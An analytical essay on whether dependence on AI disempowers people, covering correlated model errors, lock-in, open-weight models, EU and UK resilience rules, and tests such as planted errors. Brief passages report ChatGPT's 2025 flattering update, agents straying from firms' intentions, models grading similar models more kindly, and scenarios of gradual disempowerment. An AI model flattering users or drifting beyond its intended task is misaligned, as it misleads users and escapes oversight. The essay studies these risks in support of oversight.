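An office could check the earlier system, which makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no housing decisions, against a second, equally accurate system instead of an official's opinion. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, the second will repeat only two or three of the first one's errors. They will disagree about 95 times, and an official who looks into those cases will find nearly all the mistakes. If the second system instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they will disagree only 50 times, and 25 wrong decisions will go through because both systems agree on them. The office will probably find this second pair more reassuring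 because the systems agree more often, even though their disagreements reveal fewer mistakes.

Research suggests that models from different providers may make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

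*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel and colleagues (2025), describes a similar trend, in which models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It also finds that models grading other models' answers give better marks to models that resemble them. Nobody has fully explained why the errors are alike, but companies train their models on much of the same text, and some train them on the output of other companies' models.

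The 60% figure comes from tests with short questions and known answers, so it doesn't show how many mistakes two systems would share on a housing office's files. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, so two models that were both right could be counted as making the same error. The office could measure the overlap by having officials decide a few hundred files, then counting how often both systems gave the same answer and it differed from the officials' decision.

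A second model can show that the first has got worse, as an official's independent opinion can, even if the two models have always shared some blind spots. It is least useful for catching errors that both models have had from the start. An official who works from the original documents also has blind spots, but they are more likely to differ from the models'.

Shared errors also affect people who never chose a system. If five landlords use different AI products that all misread the same kind of payslip, all five can refuse the same applicant, so having several landlords to choose from doesn't help her.

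### Will switching stay easy?

Switching between models is usually easy at present, because the main companies sell similar products and many programs can call any of them with small changes. Narayanan and Kapur's *Up the Stack* describes leading models as largely undifferentiated, with low switching costs. People who think AI is an ordinary technology in this respect can cite Lockheed Martin's indifference and Cursor's 5%. They can also argue that AI users have more choice than electricity users, since households can't choose among several sets of wires.

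Narayanan and Kapur don't expect switching to stay this easy, because it threatens the companies' profits. They start from the Bertrand paradox, an old result in economics. If two firms sell the same product and buyers choose the cheaper one, each firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other. The firms keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit. That leaves nothing to pay back the trillions of dollars investors are putting into AI.

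A study of six industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity and airlines, found that most of the firms that built the infrastructure captured little of the value they created. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, then prices crashed and shareholders lost about $2 trillion. Cloud computing was one of the exceptions, because cloud companies behaved more like sellers of business software, with fees for taking data out, long spending commitments and services that work only on their own platform.

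Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to move "up the stack", selling products built on top of the model and embedding them in customers' daily work. The Pentagon's experience fits this view. Other models could replace Claude, but its connections to Maven made switching slow. One US official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the government platform's lack of connections, not its models, since he couldn't build agents on it or use it inside his inbox. Such connections make AI useful to him, and he would have to rebuild them if he changed providers.

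AI might undermine this forecast. A good coding agent could rebuild in an afternoon the connections that used to take a team of programmers a month. Customers who watched the Pentagon struggle may also insist on contracts that make leaving easier. But a business has to care about being able to leave before it needs to, and the product that is hardest to leave may also save it the most time.

von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, makes a similar prediction about individuals. Personal agents can already send emails, make reservations and buy things for their users. An agent that knows someone's habits and works through her bank, calendar and email accounts is harder to leave than a chatbot. He also worries that large companies will favour their own agents. Google already bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android phones, and Meta bundles its agent with WhatsApp and Instagram.

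Von Thun, who works for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, accepts that the market is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. Some of the information an agent holds, such as a list of favourite restaurants and shoe sizes, would be simple to move to another provider. It would be harder to move permissions that a bank has granted to one company's agent, or years of small corrections that nobody wrote down.

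Von Thun's stronger point may be that users have trouble monitoring their agents. For example, a user can't easily tell whether an agent booked a hotel because it suited her or because the hotel paid a commission. If she never sees the hotels it rejected, she has little reason to look for another agent. Von Thun wants laws that would let people move easily between agents and require agents to act in their users' interests.

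### Open-weight models as a way out

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy that the company can't alter or withdraw, so an office with its own copy could have kept using it during a suspension like Fable 5's.

Open-weight models can also let users change providers without changing models. If many firms host the same open-weight model, an office can move from one host to another, much as it might buy the same electricity from a different retailer. An office that moves from Claude to ChatGPT, by contrast, has to find out what the new model does differently.

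Users who switch to an open-weight model now give up fairly little quality. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about four months. Few housing offices would suffer from using the best model of four months ago, though a team defending a bank against hackers might. The gap is an average over many tests, so it could be much wider for a particular language or task.

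Running a copy is harder than downloading it. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they need 500 gigabytes of fast memory, while a good laptop has perhaps 32. An office could buy a specialised server, which in many places costs as much as a house, or rent one and depend on a cloud company again. Smaller models run on an ordinary gaming computer, and Epoch found in 2025 that they matched the performance of leading models within about a year of those models' release.

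The four-month gap also depends on companies continuing to publish open-weight models. If they stopped, existing copies would keep working, but the gap would grow by about a month every month. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some governments bar their own offices from using them.

An open-weight model makes it easier to replace a provider, but it does not improve users' skills. The housing office whose supplier went bankrupt in effect had a permanent copy of the model, but its staff were no better at checking drafts.

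### What the EU Data Act covers

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier for customers to switch between providers of computing power, platforms and software rented over the internet. It probably covers AI services sold this way.

A provider must let a customer leave with no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to help with the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime. The customer can take her data, including what she entered and what her use of the service produced. Providers may charge no more than the move costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all. These rules directly address the exit fees that Narayanan and Kapur describe in cloud computing.

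A customer who leaves can't take the model, because the law exempts the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A company that had trained its own version of GPT-5 could probably recover its training examples but not the model trained on them. Providers of basic computing power must help a customer get comparable results from the new service. Software providers mostly have to offer open connections and hand over the data in a usable format, so nobody has to ensure that a new AI system drafts decisions as well as the old one. Many duties also don't apply to services built mainly for one customer, which could exclude something like Maven. Providers can still legally charge penalties for ending a fixed contract early.

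The Act gives rights to customers who want to leave a provider but does little for those who want to stay. It would not have kept Fable 5 running or stopped OpenAI from dropping Cursor. It also does not require customers to plan how they would leave an important supplier, as banks must.

It helps least with giving up AI altogether. If the translation agency did that, its provider would have to return all its documents in good order, but the agency would still need 27 more translators.

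## Is dependence on AI different in kind from earlier dependence?

A translation agency that can't give up AI is in much the same position as a haulage firm that can't go back to horses. Nobody thinks the haulage firm has lost control of its affairs, so dependence on AI may be nothing new. More inspectors, backup systems and other old remedies should keep it tolerable if AI only makes old problems bigger, but they might fail however much people spend on them if AI creates a different kind of problem.

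### A machine that also chooses the sum

A person using a calculator still decides what to calculate. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, points out that AI can increasingly make that decision too. Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or washing clothes, and people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. If AI could do nearly all mental work, people might have no other work to move to.

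Letting an AI system choose the calculation can help. Calculators did little for nursing students who chose the wrong calculation, whereas an AI system that had read the prescription might catch that mistake. But a nurse who understands the calculation can also notice an impossible dose. If she relies on AI for both the arithmetic and the understanding, she has no way to check its answer.

Software was deciding which calculations to do before language models existed. The software at AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm, worked out the tax treatment as well as the arithmetic. But it did only one job, so the accountants kept the general training that later helped them relearn that job. A more general system could also have taught the new staff and answered every question about the rules, which would have left the firm with much less expertise to rebuild from.

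Electricity powers everything from incubators to electric guitars, so a technology's generality alone isn't alarming. Unlike electricity, though, AI can advise people on what to do, and people can already hand over small choices to it. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked the assistant whether to shower or eat first.

### Asking the system to check itself

The housing office could ask its AI system to review its own drafts, report on their accuracy and help design its replacement. A system that misunderstands the housing rules may do all three badly. Kulveit and colleagues think whole governments could end up in this position, because officials may need more AI to review decisions too complex for people to follow.

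Software companies already use AI to build AI products. According to the critical essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026), Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. That figure doesn't show how carefully people check the code or who decides what the program should do.

Programmers have met this problem before. They write code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine instructions. They also use the compiler to build its own next version. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a rigged compiler could plant a secret way into other programs and copy this ability into later versions of itself. Anyone who read the code would see nothing wrong. David A. Wheeler later developed a test that rebuilds the suspect compiler using an unrelated one and compares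 the results.

The housing office needs an official who can work from the original payslips, just as a dead power grid needs a few stations that can start without outside power. Her opinion doesn't come from the system, so it can be used to check the system's judgements. But two good officials might reasonably disagree about which family should get a flat, whereas Wheeler's two results should match exactly. Checking AI's judgements without AI therefore takes more work and gives a less certain answer, though it remains possible as long as somebody has the skill.

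### Judgements instead of kilowatt-hours

A housing draft or a chatbot's opinion of someone's marriage is clearly a different sort of product from electricity, which doesn't give advice. But people depended on advice long before AI. Patients rely on their doctors' judgement, and newspapers have influenced elections for centuries.

AI differs from a newspaper mainly because it gives its advice in private. When a newspaper slants its reports, its rivals and readers can see it. If an assistant nudged a million tenants towards accepting poor settlements from their landlords, each tenant would see only her own conversation. A regulator could still find the pattern by posing as many different tenants and asking the assistant the same question, but somebody would have to suspect it first.

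How persuasive AI can become is more controversial. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that many tests of persuasion involve only small sacrifices, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly.

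*AI is not normal technology* replies that evidence is already refuting this prediction. It cites suicides linked to chatbots and a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the suicides don't show whether a person could have had the same influence.

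Dependence on AI could be disempowering even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. A woman who has asked the same assistant about her tenancy for three years will probably follow its next piece of advice without special persuasion.

### Changes nobody announces

A calculator bought in 1995 still adds the same way. But the provider of a hosted AI model can change it overnight, and the user may have no way to compare the new version with the old one.

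Companies have also changed other software without most users knowing. In January 2017 Apple released an update that slowed some iPhones with worn batteries to stop them from shutting down suddenly. Most owners learned about it only in December, after a company that makes speed tests published its measurements. Apple then apologised and cut the price of new batteries.

Users may notice a large change in an AI model quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that they complained, and the company withdrew it within days. A smaller change is harder to spot. Suppose the housing office checks 100 drafts a month, and an update lowers the system's accuracy from 95% to 92%. The office should expect to find eight errors instead of five, but even an unchanged system would produce at least eight in about one month out of eight. If the office checked 1,000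 drafts, a rise from 50 errors to 80 would be hard to miss.

An office that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids unannounced changes. A contract could also require the provider to announce updates and keep the old version available for comparison. The problem is serious, but customers can reduce it with fairly ordinary precautions.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about why institutions serve people. In one of their examples, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, transport workers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because somebody pays her to work. None of them has to care about her. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century.

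People also influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company. But Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, so rulers have often had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey him. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

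If AI did this work, people would still depend on the state for pensions, courts and clean water, but the state would depend much less on them. By Emerson's reasoning, people would lose the power that came from the state needing them. For example, if a government raised $200 billion a year, $160 billion of it from what people earn and spend, a general strike that stopped all earning and spending for a month would cost it about $13 billion. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and people's share fell to $20 billion, the same strike would cost less than $2 billion.

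Disempowering dependence on AI could develop even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Employers and ministries would only have to choose AI whenever it was cheaper or better than a person. Employers that refused might lose business, and governments that refused might fall behind rival states. Companies that profited could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of using more AI.

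A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That might prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make people more dependent on the state just as the state came to need them less. They compare this with "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. Their governments can keep the army and other important groups loyal without raising the money from taxpayers, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else.

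### Less influential or unable to live

Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms this loss of influence could take. In one, relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may even get richer, but their share of influence keeps shrinking. For example, crime might fall and public services improve while voters have less and less effect on what the government does. They compare this with the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and reach more people, but their cultures have little influence within the countries they live in.

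In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities even though the economy is rich. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or companies might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. Laws could also become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. The paper describes human extinction as a plausible final result.

People might get little warning of either outcome. In a simplified model in the paper, machines gradually take over all tasks, and wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judge their security by their pay might therefore feel safest shortly before their wages collapse.

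Some examples cast doubt on the idea that people's influence depends so heavily on their usefulness. Many rich countries support pensioners fairly generously even though they do little paid work, but pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil, and it still needs its people's labour and taxes. These examples show that people can keep their influence when some of them stop working or some of the state's money comes from elsewhere, but not what would happen if hardly anyone's work mattered.

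AI doesn't yet do most of the work in any country, so this part of the argument is about the future. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe a problem that could begin much sooner. If employers and students expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it. The shortage of trained people then gives employers another reason to use AI.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Hospitals ignored him, and Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%. If hospitals had taken his advice, the prediction alone would have left them short of specialists they still need. A student may find such a prediction harder to ignore, because she could spend years training for work that disappears.

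### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor think AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet. They still expect it to change society profoundly, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs.

They expect slow change because a better AI method has to become a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Owners gained much more once they redesigned their factories around production lines.

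Organisations also have good reasons to be careful. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless for an early warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but the difference between trying AI and depending on it still matters.

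They agree with critics of human oversight that people can't usefully approve every AI decision. Reviewers would end up approving decisions without properly checking them, or the organisation would lose business to less careful competitors. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as regular audits, automatic shut-offs, limited permissions and reversible actions. As AI takes over more tasks, they expect people to spend more of their working time telling AI what to do and controlling it.

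If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, institutions will continue to need people, so Kulveit and colleagues' most worrying scenario won't happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. For example, an AI system can't remove a legal restriction just by improving its own design. But they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems can repeatedly build better versions of themselves, which is called recursive self-improvement.

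### Slow change can still be new

The critical essay accepts that AI may spread slowly at first, but argues that the slow pace would reflect institutions rather than AI itself. A change could take 50 years and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will eventually be able to replace people in much of what they do.

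Chess is a useful test of whether people will keep a role in controlling AI. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people and computers played as teams. For years a good team could beat the best computer. *AI is not normal technology* says that by about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people add little in chess, but they blame the need for very fast calculation, which they think is unusual in real work. The essay answers that AI also improved greatly on people's efforts to predict protein shapes, where speed wasn't the main obstacle.

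Protein shapes and chess games have clear right answers, so we can't learn much from them about jobs that involve competing values. A housing office would still need somebody to decide how much priority to give a sick child over a family that has waited longer. But people might hand that decision to AI even if they could still make it well and AI were no better at it.

The essay also claims that all earlier technology complemented human thinking, which isn't quite true, since calculators replaced some of it. It is more convincing on the broader point that electricity became normal after people had spent decades learning to live with it and regulate it, so calling AI normal now partly assumes that people will manage the same with AI.

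Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which excludes systems such as the one the Pentagon struggled to replace. But they think non-military AI can pose serious risks even as a normal technology, including mass surveillance, concentration of power and the decline of democracy.

Our dependence on AI could be disempowering even if AI is a normal technology. Horizon was a normal accounting system by almost any standard, but it still disempowered the sub-postmasters. Conversely, people could still be well able to monitor, contest and replace an AI system unlike any earlier machine, provided they built institutions to do so.

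### Trusting experts nobody can check

Perhaps AI only adds to a helplessness people already live with. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who spent roughly 50 years of combined work on the equipment and another 50 collecting data. No one person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team reached a particular number in the paper.

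Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something without having evidence for it yourself, as long as you have good reason to think that somebody else has good evidence. A patient may not understand why her doctor thinks she has a heart condition, but she can find out whether he is a qualified cardiologist. She can also ask another doctor about him, although she then has to trust that doctor. If she insisted on working everything out herself, she would usually end up with worse beliefs.

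By this reasoning, a patient who trusts a well-tested AI system is no more helpless than one who trusts a doctor. A good independent trial gives her a reason to trust the system, even if neither she nor its maker can explain how it reached a particular diagnosis.

Hardwig's argument, however, requires that some expert in the chain has the evidence. He also thinks a layperson can reasonably refuse to trust an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Other experts need to worry less about a colleague's motives because they can test his arguments and catch him out, and the layperson relies on them to do so.

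AI could weaken this protection if the experts all rely on the same system. Suppose three doctors each get a certain kind of diagnosis right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be right almost 90% of the time. Now suppose all three adopt the answer of an AI system that is right 85% of the time. Each doctor is now more accurate, but the panel's accuracy has fallen from almost 90% to 85%. The doctors will also stop disagreeing, so the patient will lose a useful sign that her case is difficult. To avoid this, the doctors, like the housing officials, would have to record their own opinions before seeing the AI's answer.

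Hardwig also addressed only the question of when it is rational to believe an expert. Someone can have excellent reasons to trust an adviser and still be in the adviser's power. A tenant might sensibly believe her landlord's surveyor about the state of the roof, but that wouldn't protect her if the landlord decided to evict her.

### Did people ever have control?

People can't lose control they never had. Benefit claimants had to deal with unhelpful officials long before governments used algorithms, and few households had any say in how engineers built the electricity grid.

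Some research suggests that ordinary voters have little control even in a democracy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States. They found that average citizens' wishes had almost no effect on policy once they accounted for what wealthy people and organised interest groups wanted. But in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often.

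Even voters with little control can lose some of it, so whether AI has disempowered someone depends on what she could do before. Sub-postmasters never controlled the Post Office, but most once had paper accounts they could use to defend themselves, and the Horizon accounting system took that protection away. By contrast, an applicant who could never challenge a housing official's decisions loses no control if an AI system makes them instead and she still can't challenge them. She might even be better off if the official was prejudiced.

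Kulveit and colleagues argue that today's institutions would serve people much less well if the institutions no longer needed them. They don't claim that these institutions are just or that they always give people what they want. People with very little formal control can still have influence because institutions need them. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers, although officials kept most of them from voting. They boycotted the segregated buses for 381 days, and the bus company lost much of its income. The boycott didn't end bus segregation on its own, since that also took a court case, but it put pressure on a company that depended on their fares.

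### Which differences are new in kind?

| What AI can do | A close precedent | Kind or degree? | Does it apply to today's AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what to do as well as do it | AccComp's tax software | Degree | Yes, in many tasks |
| Help to check, repair or replace itself | Compilers that build their own next version | Degree, as long as people can also check without it | Partly |
| Give judgements and advice | Doctors and newspapers | Kind, compared with electricity; degree, compared with human advisers | Yes |
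| Change without the user noticing | Updates to phones | Kind, compared with calculators; degree, compared with other software | Yes, if a provider hosts it |
| Let institutions manage without people | States that live on oil | Kind, if it goes nearly all the way | No |

Institutions' need for people would probably shrink in small steps. A government that gets 70% of its taxes from its people instead of 80% has hardly changed. But if the share fell close to zero, and AI also ran the offices and police, then strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey would lose their force together. Those pressures often helped people win the right to vote and to regulate companies, and people might need them again to defend those rights. More inspectors wouldn't solve this, because a government that didn't need its people would have less reason to employ inspectors who answered to them.

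The differences of degree can also add up. AccComp's accountants lost the ability to check one program, but it changed only when its maker updated it for a change in the law, and it never advised them on whether to keep it. A general AI system might do the work, advise the managers about its own performance and change every few weeks. An organisation could manage any one of these alone, but together they would make it much harder to find out what had gone wrong, even if the system were no more capable than the ones people already use.

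## How could one test whether a particular dependence is disempowering?

Banks have to work out how they would cope if a technology they depend on failed, and regulators check their answers. Other organisations could use much of this method to test their dependence on AI, but the method leaves out one of the main things they need to know.

### The longest tolerable breakdown

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers in the United Kingdom, requires each firm to list the services it provides to outsiders that could, if they failed, endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or the country's financial system. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption it could tolerate. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include other limits, such as the number of payments that fail.

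A firm can find the limit by imagining longer and longer breakdowns. If it decides that the country could manage without one of its services for four days, but that a fifth day would threaten financial stability, the limit has to be shorter than five days. The firm must assume that the breakdown will happen, so it can't set a longer limit on the grounds that a failure seems unlikely. The limit also applies at the busiest times.

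The firm then has to identify the people, technology and information that the service needs, and test whether it could stay within the limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. It can't blame a supplier if it exceeds the limit. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a 24-hour Microsoft outage in November 2026. A bank with a 12-hour limit for a service that ran on the affected systems would have needed another way to provide it within that time.

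### Exit plans and critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied to financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses outside technology for a critical or important function must have a documented and tested exit strategy for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The strategy has to identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the work to another provider or bring it back in-house. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, firms' contracts must also include rights to end the contract and to move their data.

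DORA also lets EU supervisors designate some suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. They have to consider four things:

- how far the effects of a large failure would spread
- how important the supplier's customers are to the financial system
- how much those customers rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace

The last of these, substitutability, depends on whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them. A supplier with several competitors can therefore still count as hard to replace.

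The European Supervisory Authorities began with the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers as critical. These included cloud companies, data centres and network providers, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and SAP among them.

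### Have regulators applied these rules to AI companies?

By early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight of suppliers, told Reuters that AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no date.

The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) announced the UK's first four "critical third parties" in July: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more followed in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* notes that regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as well, according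 to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

Outside suppliers already provide a lot of the AI that British finance uses. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes the result in its title from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. High-materiality systems are roughly those that matter most to the firm.

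For now, the authorities mostly deal with AI companies through their customers. On 31 July 2026, the EU's financial supervisors published a statement on how firms should manage the risks of the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq, it put no new legal duties on the companies that make the models. The authorities have also worried a great deal about hackers. In August, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned about the risks of advanced AI. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) described this as a warning about cyber risks.

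Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body that makes recommendations to regulators and financial firms. In October 2025, the board published advice on monitoring AI in finance, including a case study of firms' reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI. In June 2026, it proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. These covered human oversight and tracking a system's performance, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

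In its proposals, the FSB paid particular attention to agents, warning that one could stray from what a firm intended without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly (Reuters, *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents*, 2026). In the final version, published in October, it told firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must get a person's approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. These practices aren't legally binding.

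### A service can keep running and still be wrong

Impact tolerances and exit plans mainly protect the continuity of a service. Suppose a bank's AI system starts rejecting good loan applicants after an update and continues for three years without an outage. The bank could stay well within its impact tolerance the whole time. It could also have an excellent plan for switching suppliers and never use it, because nobody has noticed the mistaken rejections.

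The rules go slightly further than this. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that stopping a service may do less harm than continuing it, for example when a firm can't be sure its data are correct. A firm also has to consider the people a service needs, which could include people who can judge the system's output. The Financial Stability Board's practices call for human oversight too. But a trigger for human approval only ensures that somebody has to click "approve". To find out whether that person would notice a mistake, the firm has to test her with output that contains some.

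A fuller test would therefore combine four measures:

- how many planted errors staff catch
- how many challenged outputs somebody reverses
- how well people work during a planned period without the system
- how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to restore the function by another route

### Planting errors

Airports already test their security staff this way. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to spot it, and the software then reveals that the threat was false. An office could similarly put a few deliberately wrong drafts among those its AI system produces, as long as someone removes them before they reach an applicant.

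Planting errors in the system's output tests whether staff can monitor it and whether they do. But planting too many may keep staff unusually alert, which would make them look better at monitoring than they are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

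Staff can also do well by rejecting nearly every draft, so the office has to count how many correct drafts they reject too. Heydari cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, but no better at telling good ones from bad ones. An office that counted only rejections, or only acceptances, would misread a result like this.

Small tests are unreliable too. If staff catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their measured rate is 80%, but their true rate could easily be between about 58% and 92%.

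Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this for software in the 1970s. For example, reviewers might find 16 of 20 planted errors and 24 real ones. If they found 80% of both kinds, there were 30 real errors and six remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, so the best errors to plant are ones the system has made before.

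### Counting reversals

The share of challenged decisions that are reversed is some evidence of whether people can contest decisions. But a high share can mean that the appeals process works well, that the original decisions were bad, or that only people with strong cases appealed.

For example, in 2023, private insurers in the US government's Medicare programme refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed about 82% of those. The 82% doesn't show that patients could easily correct a mistake. Insurers reversed fewer than one in ten of all refusals, and nobody knows how many of the patients who didn't appeal would have won.

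A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. The Post Office rarely accepted that Horizon's figures were wrong, but that was not evidence that they were right. To interpret a reversal rate, someone independent has to decide a random sample of cases afresh, including unchallenged ones. Recording how long reversals take also helps, because a family that wins its appeal after two years may already have lost its flat.

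### Switching the system off for a while

Google's engineers used an internal system called Chubby to coordinate other programs. It failed so rarely that teams built products that couldn't work without it, often without realising. According to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), the engineers responded by deliberately taking Chubby down in any quarter when it hadn't failed enough by itself. Teams that depended on Chubby then found out on an ordinary working day, when somebody could turn it back on.

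A planned period without an AI system shows whether people can still do its work. Almost everyone will be slower, so an organization should compare the result with the minimum it could accept, much as a bank uses an impact tolerance. Suppose a housing office normally decides 150 applications a day and must decide at least 20 urgent ones to prevent homelessness. It could cope with a short breakdown if it can decide 40 a day without AI, but not if it can decide only 10.

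An office can also get a misleading result. Staff who know the date of the test may finish the hard files beforehand or leave them until afterwards. A day may be too short to show the effects of a growing backlog, and some people may quietly use a chatbot on their phones. It is also hard to tell from a poor result whether staff are out of practice, short-handed or not trying very hard.

Switching a system off can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, such as applicants or patients whose cases contain mistakes that the AI would catch and staff would miss. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's final report on a similar danger, that firms that don't adopt AI may be less able to detect cyber attacks. A bank would therefore be foolish to switch off its defences for a test, but it could run the test on a copy of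 its systems.

### Restoring the function another way

The fourth measure is closest to an exit plan. It needs one answer for moving to another AI supplier, which might take days, and another for returning the work to people, which might take years.

Paper estimates of how long it would take to replace an AI system tend to be too optimistic. The Pentagon set itself six months to replace Claude and took more than seven. An organisation can get a better estimate by moving a small part of the work off the system and timing it. Even that estimate may be too low if other organisations need the same help at the same time.

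### Electricity as a control

A sound test should find that dependence on electricity is usually ordinary. If it doesn't, the test is probably measuring how useful a technology is.

A hospital's dependence on electricity would do well on most of the measures. If somebody put the wrong voltage on a circuit, an electrician with a meter would find it in minutes. The hospital can take a dispute over its electricity bill to a regulator or a court. It can also practise for a power cut by running its generators, as many hospitals do every month, while keeping the life-support machines supplied.

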